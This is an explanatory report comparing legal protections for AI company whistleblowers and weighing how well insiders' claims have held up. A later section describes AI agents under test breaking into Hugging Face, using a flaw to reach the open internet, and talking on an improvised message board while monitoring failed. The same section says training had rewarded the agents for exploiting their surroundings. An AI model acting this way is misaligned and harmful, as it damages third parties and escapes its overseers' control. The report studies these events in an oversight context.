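California, New York and the European Union now give some legal protection to AI company employees who take a safety concern to the right official, and Illinois will strengthen its rules in January 2027. Employees who take the same concern to a journalist have almost no protection in the United States and only conditional protection in Europe. A federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

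Suppose a researcher trains models at a frontier AI company and has no safety duties. She notices her colleagues have stopped checking the code that AI writes for the company's training systems, much as Jacob Coxon described to the New York City Council. No law forbids this. She tells a reporter, and the company fires her. Whether she has a case depends on whom the law covers, what they may report and to whom, what they must believe when they report it, and what a court can do for them.

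| Law | Who | What | To whom | Belief | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Reasonable cause | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees |
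| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Any lawbreaking, or a danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Reasonable belief | Front pay, $10,000 penalty, punitive damages |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act, with SB 315's additions from January 2027 | Employees | Any lawbreaking, or a danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, government agencies | Good faith | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
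| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security gaps, breaches of federal law, neglected dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds | Compensation, interim relief |

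The researcher would probably lose under every American law in the table, mainly because she went to a reporter. The other reasons vary by state and matter to employees who are willing to use an official channel.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its whistleblower chapter protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a stolen model, deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

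The training researcher probably doesn't qualify, though she could argue that writing sound training code is part of managing the risk. The definition also leaves out contractors and does not mention former employees, who have given most of the testimony since 2024. A company can influence how many people qualify by how it writes job descriptions.

SB 1047 would have protected employees in general, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing risk. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase about risk work to restrict which employees qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, according to a California Legislature analysis, just over three weeks before Newsom signed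 it. Industry groups including TechNet had earlier opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They were objecting to the bill as a whole, so it is unclear who asked for the narrower definition.

SB 53 protects safety staff and hardly anyone else, even though safety staff are the employees most exposed to the duty speech objection.

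A covered employee may report either a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

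- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activity doesn't count, and neither does information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

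These limits exclude some complaints insiders have made. Alex Turner objected to what the Pentagon might lawfully do with Google's models. The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode" feared harm spread across many users rather than a single disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack by AI agents, but to be protected, an employee who predicted the attack would have needed reason to expect far more damage than it seems to have caused.

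SB 53 also protects reports only if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although the statute requires that office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. It also omits outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak was probably a covered employee at OpenAI, but SB 53 would not clearly protect what he told METR, even if his account of his dismissal is right.

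SB 53 did help employees outside safety teams by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Bommasani and colleagues gave a company ignoring its own safety policy as an example of a danger that broke no law, but this is now illegal for these large developers. Any employee can report it to the authorities under section 1102.5, California's older law on reports of lawbreaking, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. If the company's framework had promised that people would review AI-written code, the training researcher could have gone to the attorney general with legal protection. But companies write their own frameworks, and a vague one gives employees less to report.

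The rules of proof favour employees. A covered employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Retaliation can still be difficult to prove, but more of the burden falls on the company, which holds the records. A judge can grant temporary relief early in the case and, when deciding whether to do so, must consider whether the dismissal will frighten colleagues. The judge can also keep the order in force during an appeal. But the penalties of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules do not apply to retaliation.

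### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to contain no whistleblower protection. Employees in New York instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. Until an amendment took effect in 2022, they had to show an actual violation of law that created a danger. The business newspaper CNYBJ reported that the amendment would require only a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger, and would extend the law to independent contractors. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists the new remedies, including front pay (compensation for future lost earnings), punitive damages and the right to a jury trial.

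Under section 740, the training researcher would not need to point to a broken law. In most cases, she would have to try to tell her employer before going to a public body. Elected local governments count as public bodies, so an employee in New York could probably have told the City Council what Coxon told it and still been protected. But most of the companies' research staff work in California.

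Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and that the law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk opens with wording similar to California's.

LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, says the new act gives individuals no right to sue. But SB 315 also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, and employees can sue under that act. Since January 2025, the general act has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers, even when no law is broken. Tech Policy Press treats New York as the exception because state laws mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, but Illinois seems to be another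 exception.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315's whistleblower obligations start in January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. So during 2027, employees will have fewer AI-specific violations to report.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover far more people than SB 53. It applies to current and former employees and contractors of any business engaged in commerce, whatever their jobs, so the training researcher would qualify. It protects two kinds of report:

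- An **AI security vulnerability** is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. William Saunders' statement that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 fits this almost exactly.
- An **AI violation** is either a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

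Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete the phrase about responding appropriately. They argue that employees would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, such as the minutes of one meeting about code review. The objection is sound but slightly overstated. The bill protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she could be wrong about how well the company responded and still be protected. But deleting the phrase would spare the first few whistleblowers from having to establish in court what it means.

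Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, their supervisors, or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists, but an employee could tell a member of Congress, who could then hold a hearing or publicise the matter.

Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could normally go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

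Double back pay sounds generous, but much of an AI researcher's pay is equity. Gitau and colleagues point out that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and want the bill to cover equity explicitly. They identify several other gaps:

- **Outside evaluators.** Researchers at an organisation that tests a company's models work for that organisation, not the company, so the bill might not protect them if they reported the company.
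- **Visas.** The bill does not mention immigration status. Skilled workers on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, which makes dismissal much more frightening for them.
- **State law.** An employee could report a breach of federal law but not, on that ground, a breach of SB 53, although the states have passed more AI safety legislation than Congress.
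- **Deterrence.** A company that retaliated would compensate the employee but pay no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation, and a ban on discouraging reports modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.
- **Public disclosure.** They would protect employees who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

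A whistleblower law's definition of who qualifies for protection can decide most cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who complained that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed under the Labor Department's narrow reading of the law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress eventually amended the law. A narrow definition could exclude an AI evaluator in the same way.

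Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed the introduction as the bill's latest action.

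In June 2026, as Tech Policy Press reports, Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows other amendments to that bill "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators may take them up later but don't have to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed when its new term begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

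Even campaigners who rely on whistleblowers have put other demands ahead of protecting them. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding safety standards. Their minimum demands did not include whistleblower protections, which they listed among further measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

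### The European Union

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and since 2 August 2026 Article 87 of the AI Act has extended it to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects almost anyone with a work-related connection to a company, including contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues who help them.

The directive protects reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without literally breaking it, but not reports of dangers that no rule addresses. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. So a practice that is dangerous but legal in California may be a breach in Europe. The training researcher could argue that a company that leaves AI-written code unchecked has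 failed to reduce a systemic risk. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the directive covered it.

She could report to her employer or go directly to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask them follow-up questions, which solves one of the main problems with the anonymous signatures on the 2024 letter.

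The directive can also protect disclosures to the press. An employee may go public if she has told the authorities and they take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with it or unable to prevent retaliation. This is fairly close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter. The researcher who went straight to a reporter would have to fit one of these exceptions, and unchecked code probably isn't an emergency. Her position would be much stronger if she had told the AI Office first and waited.

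In court, she would only have to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court would presume retaliation, and the company would have to prove that it acted on other grounds. The directive also shields employees from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. National laws set the compensation.

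Geography is the biggest limit on EU protection for most of the insiders who have spoken since 2024. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but could hardly expect a European court to get her job back. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, which is also outside the EU.

### What companies' own policies are worth

SB 53 makes part of a company's internal reporting policy a legal duty. A large frontier developer must let covered employees who believe in good faith that a danger exists report it anonymously. It must send that employee monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights. In the EU, companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven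 days, and give feedback within three months.

Beyond these duties, employees mostly depend on companies' voluntary promises. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff would have an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent them from raising safety concerns.

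Such promises probably make some employees more willing to speak, but an employee who relied on one might be unable to enforce it. American employers commonly state that staff policies are not contracts and that the company can change them at any time. An employee would have a much stronger claim if the promise were in a signed agreement.

A company could also put its reporting policy in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. The attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply, or for a materially false statement about compliance. But the dismissed employee could not bring that case, and $1 million is trivial for companies of this size. The 2024 letter asked companies to commit to its principles without saying how anyone would enforce them, and enforcement remains the weakest part of most internal policies.

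### What 30 earlier cases suggest

Too few AI whistleblowers have tested these laws for anyone to know how well they work. California's attorney general must produce an anonymised report on covered employees' disclosures every year from January 2027. For now, the best evidence comes from other industries.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on most of them, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Where information was missing, the paper gives a range. For example, 57 percent of the whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation, or 67 percent if all the unclear cases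 are counted.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Motives | At least 87% had a partly moral motive and at least 33% had a grudge |
| Money | 27% had some financial motive |
| Anonymity | 13% (four people) sought it; all four got it, but two later lost it |
| Retaliation | 57–67% suffered it, including unjust dismissal (20–30%) and death threats (13–23%) |
| Career | Harmed in 43–57% of cases and helped in 17–30% |
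| Route | Half went outside the organisation first; at least 83% did so in the end |

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers reported through a legal process that could have paid them, so the finding on money shows little about what people do when a reward is available. Beri and Baker therefore rely more on experiments and on the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. That programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker recommend a higher percentage for AI unless the fines are very large, because whistleblowers may be giving up exceptionally well-paid careers. Any such scheme only works if there are fines to share, which is also the main weakness of New York City's reward bill.

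Beri and Baker acknowledge the sample's limits. It contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show what separates them from people who failed or stayed silent. It also overrepresents famous cases, which probably explains why so few sought anonymity. This bias may inflate the retaliation figure too, since a dismissal is more newsworthy than a quiet transfer. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on a figure like 60 percent.

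The finding on motives is also less certain than it looks, because whistleblowers and sympathetic reporters both have reason to emphasise conscience. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, but they were still inferring motives from published stories. A separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found similar motives. The finding that whistleblowers move from internal to external reporting is probably the most useful for legislators, and other research supports it. It suggests that a law protecting only internal reports would stop protecting many people just when they give up on their employer.

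### The case against broader protection

Each additional person allowed to receive a report could leak a company's secrets. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting employees' reports from public records requests and directing officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports on. The federal bill has no equivalent rule, although it covers reports about security gaps and lets employees send them to any member of Congress. Such a report could describe in detail how to steal a model, and few congressional offices are equipped to protect that information.

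This is a good argument for a secure office with expert staff, but not for protecting fewer employees. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials when they report a suspected breach of law. Extending that protection to reports of serious but lawful dangers would be a fairly small step if the disclosures stayed confidential.

The harder problem is that people can present a disagreement as a danger. Two competent researchers may read the same test result differently. If one loses an argument over releasing a model, reports the decision, and later gets a poor performance review, the company may have to defend that review in court. Gitau and colleagues' proposal to presume retaliation for 90 days after a report would make such disputes more common. The law for US government employees excludes most disagreements over lawful policy decisions, and the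 federal AI bill could do the same.

Gitau and colleagues and Tech Policy Press both find the decades of case law on the phrase "substantial and specific danger" reassuring. It should screen out vague complaints, but it may also screen out much of what AI insiders want to say. A 10 percent chance of human extinction is substantial, but a judge might not find it specific. The training researcher's complaint about unchecked code would do better because it identifies a practice, where it happens and how it could go wrong. Many resignation statements would probably fail this test even if sent to a regulator.

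Rewards and wider protection would also bring in more weak reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely lead to penalties. That is right about deterrence, but staff still have to read the tips, and critics think the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is far too small. A new AI office would need people who can evaluate claims about frontier models, and it would have to compete for them with AI companies, which pay them very well.

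None of these objections justifies SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee. A training researcher who reports to the attorney general puts no more secrets at risk than a safety researcher who makes the same report, and she may know more about how the company trains its models.

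## How far the insiders' claims have been borne out

Most whistleblower laws protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong. How far to trust AI insiders also depends on how often they have been right. So far, their claims about what a company did have held up well where documents or other witnesses have emerged. Their judgements of company culture have mixed support, and nobody can yet test their most alarming forecasts.

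| Claim | Speaker | Kind | What later evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened leavers' vested equity to stop them criticising it | Kokotajlo and other former staff | First-hand fact | OpenAI's own documents confirm it |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval | Kokotajlo | Second-hand fact | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it; other insiders support the rest |
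| The Superalignment team struggled to get computing power | Leike | First-hand fact | Several colleagues confirm it |
| OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests | Two unnamed employees | First-hand fact and judgement | OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in largely confirms it |
| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner | First-hand fact | Sworn evidence from two others supports it |
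| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders | First-hand fact | Unchecked, but later security flaws make it more plausible |
| AI writes most of the companies' code, and staff no longer check it carefully | Coxon | First-hand fact | Colleagues support the first half; the second is unchecked |
| People building AI think it could kill everyone | Coxon | Colleagues' beliefs | Two senior colleagues agreed publicly |
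| Safety took "a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI | Leike | Judgement of culture | Mixed, but mostly in Leike's favour |
| OpenAI's staff have not taken in what is at stake | Coxon | Judgement of culture | Statements by three of them count mildly against it |
| OpenAI dismissed three researchers for speaking up | Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Inference about motive | Disputed |
| AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years | Saunders | Forecast | Open until September 2027 |
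| AI may escape human control, take over or cause extinction | Coxon, Turner, Hubinger, Kokotajlo | Forecast | Untestable so far |

None of the first-hand factual claims in the table has clearly turned out to be false. This record is good, but it probably overstates the insiders' reliability a little, because people outside the companies have not managed to check several of the claims, and reporters tend to publish the accusations they can support.

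### The exit terms

The claim about OpenAI's exit terms is the best confirmed, because Vox published the contracts and Altman admitted the provision existed. The claim therefore no longer depends on whether Kokotajlo was honest, resentful or too worried about AI.

The documents prove that OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity, but not that it did so. The company said it never had, and no former employee appears to have contradicted that statement.

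The threat also made other claims harder to check. The Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) relied on people who would speak only anonymously. They said they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

### Microsoft's test in India

Kokotajlo had said in June 2024 that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the deployment safety board it shared with OpenAI.

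Some of this had been public for over a year. Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what users elsewhere were seeing by February 2023. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India.

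In 2024, it remained unclear which model Microsoft had used and whether the board had approved it. Microsoft had said in a 2023 statement that the board reviewed models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", and that GPT-4 had gone through this process. This statement could be true even if Kokotajlo was right, because the review may have come after the test in India.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models. Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The site says the confirmation came after The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman in April 2026, though Microsoft may have admitted it earlier.

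The New Yorker also found better witnesses to the missing approval than Kokotajlo, who had only heard about it. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an OpenAI employee took board member Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

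It is still unclear who was most at fault. Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership did not know about it at the time. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the advice came from someone junior. If anyone at OpenAI objected beforehand, Microsoft deserves more of the blame for the test itself, but that would not excuse Altman for not telling the board.

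Shaw may just have passed on bad information from colleagues, but Microsoft could look up which model it had used, and its flat denial was wrong. Kokotajlo was right, even though he was repeating what others had told him. A sensible reader in June 2024 would probably have trusted Microsoft slightly more than Kokotajlo.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI had committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" when it announced the team in July 2023, though Leike did not accuse the company of breaking a promise.

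In Kahn's article, published four days after Leike's posts, six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set the team's regular allocation every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between allocations. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for flex capacity, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

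Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that the team's share was 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, according to thezvi. One researcher added that most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers thought OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

Leike's complaint is therefore well supported. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear, because one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant:

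- 20 percent in each of the four years;
- 5 percent a year, which adds up to 20;
- 1 or 2 percent a year at first, with most of the computing power coming in the fourth year.

The 1 to 2 percent figure also has a slightly different base from the promise, which covered a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The New Yorker's sources described a share of the company's total, which was presumably growing. If the total had doubled, 2 percent of it would equal 4 percent of the original amount, close to 5 percent a year.

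On the third reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team after ten months. But this reading is very generous, and OpenAI's leaders don't seem to have relied on it. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that account is right, OpenAI had recruited and retained researchers with a promise that one of its top executives never expected it to keep. Leike told the magazine that announcing the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

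Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Ilya Sutskever's influence, but another said the problem had existed from the start. The first account suggests that the team suffered from a power struggle, and the second that OpenAI never gave its work much priority.

All of these people had some connection to the team, and the two groups of sources may overlap, so they don't amount to ten independent witnesses. Most research teams also want more computing power than they get. This complaint is stronger than most, though, because OpenAI had publicly named a figure and did not respond when Kahn asked about it.

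### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carried its report. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

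The emails are unusually good evidence because the employees wrote them before the break-in, without hindsight. OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August, confirmed much of what the employees had feared. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, and its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

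Besides the poor monitoring, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued.

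The employees had identified a real weakness, but better monitoring alone might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did not stop the tests even when people and tools noticed something. The executives' reply about release dates may be a better explanation of why the tests continued than the employees' complaint.

Constantin reports that OpenAI later tested new monitors on a replay of the incident, and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the employees' view that OpenAI could have monitored its models much better. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because engineers who already know how an attack happened can build a monitor especially suited to catching it.

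OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and knew it had to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report. His reply did not deny the claims. Constantin reports that House Democrats complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of an earlier reply, on 31 August, to questions from members of Congress about its security incidents.

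Even this case calls for caution, because staff at a company of several thousand people probably send many worried emails, and newspapers hear about the ones that came true. Knowing how many similar warnings came to nothing would help in judging how seriously executives should have taken this one. Even a large number would not excuse OpenAI for continuing after the alerts in May and June.

### Claims with partial support or none

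Toner's complaint about Altman gained support during the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. She had voted with Toner to dismiss Altman, so her evidence is not very independent. Murati, a more independent witness, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati now runs a competing company, but while at OpenAI she had helped make the decisions that denied Leike's team computing power, so she was hardly an ally of the safety researchers.

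Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. This fits Leike's remark about shiny products, but Campbell had left after OpenAI closed her team, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. Piedmont Exedra reported that she also dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, months after OpenAI had dissolved it. She or the reporter may have confused it with AGI Readiness. However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it failed safety tests, so the company does not always put products ahead of safety.

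Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that many key safety researchers had left OpenAI, which was easy to confirm. Fortune (2024) had listed eight departures three weeks earlier, besides those of Leike and Sutskever. His claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 is harder to assess. Independent researchers told the Times in 2026 that they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's source code. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. These flaws make Saunders's general picture of weak security more believable, but they concern access by outsiders two years later, while his claim was about staff bypassing access controls before 2024.

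Coxon's claim that staff no longer check AI-written code carefully is among the most important in the table, but no published evidence settles it. OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three researchers are still disputed.

### Why inside access helps less with forecasts

An insider who reports a fact has often observed it directly. Forecasting also requires a theory of how the technology will develop and how people will respond to it, and working at an AI company gives little special insight into either. A researcher who has used an unreleased model knows roughly what the public will see in a few months, which is a real advantage in predicting the next year but of little use over a decade.

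Forecasts like Saunders's AGI timeline are hard to score. He called it "plausible" that AGI would arrive within three years, a period that ends in September 2027, and progress since his testimony has made the forecast look sensible. By late 2026, OpenAI had announced a mathematical breakthrough and, according to Coxon, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. But "plausible" is too vague for the forecast to be proved wrong. If AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline, Saunders can fairly say that he never called it likely.

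He did put a number on his other forecast, giving at least a 10 percent chance of something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years. That forecast is hard to judge because it is unclear what counts. Some would say that agents able to break into companies already qualify, and others would wait for an actual catastrophe.

Even a precise forecast of this kind provides very little evidence when it expires. Suppose one person gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by a certain date and another gives 1 percent. If nothing happens, the first person had given that outcome 90 percent and the second 99 percent, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1 (99 divided by 90). It would take about 25 separate, uneventful forecasts to favour the second person by ten to one. A forecast of extinction that came true could not be scored at all, because nobody would be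 alive to do it.

The insiders also disagree about how likely disaster is. Their estimates range from Hubinger's 10 percent or more to Kokotajlo's 70 percent, with Turner's one in three in between. Some of the spread comes from their forecasting different events over different periods, but probably not all of it. If working at these companies revealed how large the danger was, the insiders should give similar figures.

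Most of the experts in the 2022 survey that The New Atlantis cited presumably had no access to unreleased frontier models, yet their typical estimate of the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe was close to Hubinger's. Many of them might give a different figure now, but the survey suggests that most of the worry comes from publicly available arguments.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to an early test of the insiders' fears. The Next Web reported that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. The break-in makes loss of control easier to imagine than it was in 2024. But people did stop the agents, and Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The extinction forecasts depend on whether people could still stop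 much more capable systems, which the July incident can't show.

Forecasts about a company's own behaviour are more useful. Zoë Hitzig predicted that OpenAI's later advertisements would break its published rules. She had some inside knowledge of the pressures involved, the forecast doesn't depend on any theory of superintelligence, and anyone with a ChatGPT account can help check it.

### Bias among insiders and companies

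Safety researchers often share beliefs about AI because they have read the same arguments, worked in the same few places and, in many cases, taken the job because they were already worried. Agreement among ten of them on the chance of extinction is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their views separately. Shared beliefs have far less effect on factual reports, such as how many chips a team received.

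The people who speak are also an unusual sample, since satisfied employees have no reason to resign in public. The joint letter of July 2026 showed that concern went well beyond the few who had resigned, but most staff had not signed it by the first evening. Presumably some disagreed, some were afraid, and some had not seen it. An independent, anonymous survey of all staff would be a much better guide to what employees believe. None of the companies appears to have published one.

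A serious concern is that some insiders have grievances that give them a reason to present the company badly. The three dismissed researchers lost their jobs, Toner and McCauley lost a fight over control of OpenAI, and Leike lost an argument about resources. The simplest protection is evidence that predates the dispute, such as the emails about monitoring or a director's notes from the time.

Some former employees now criticise AI companies for a living. The Times asked Kokotajlo, who runs a nonprofit, to comment on OpenAI's security more than two years after he left the company. He blamed careless training as well as poor security, and added that other companies were not much better. He may well be right, but he can't know much more about OpenAI's current practices than other close observers do. Turner worked at Google but writes about OpenAI with Amber Scorah and Koch, who help whistleblowers.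 They point out that OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Readers can check this without trusting Turner, and should treat it as advocacy based on public information rather than as inside testimony.

Insiders who hold equity usually have a reason to keep quiet, since bad news can lower the value of their shares. Some suspect that frightening claims can instead raise that value by serving as marketing. A forecast of superhuman AI might do so, but a complaint that executives ignored a warning about monitoring probably wouldn't.

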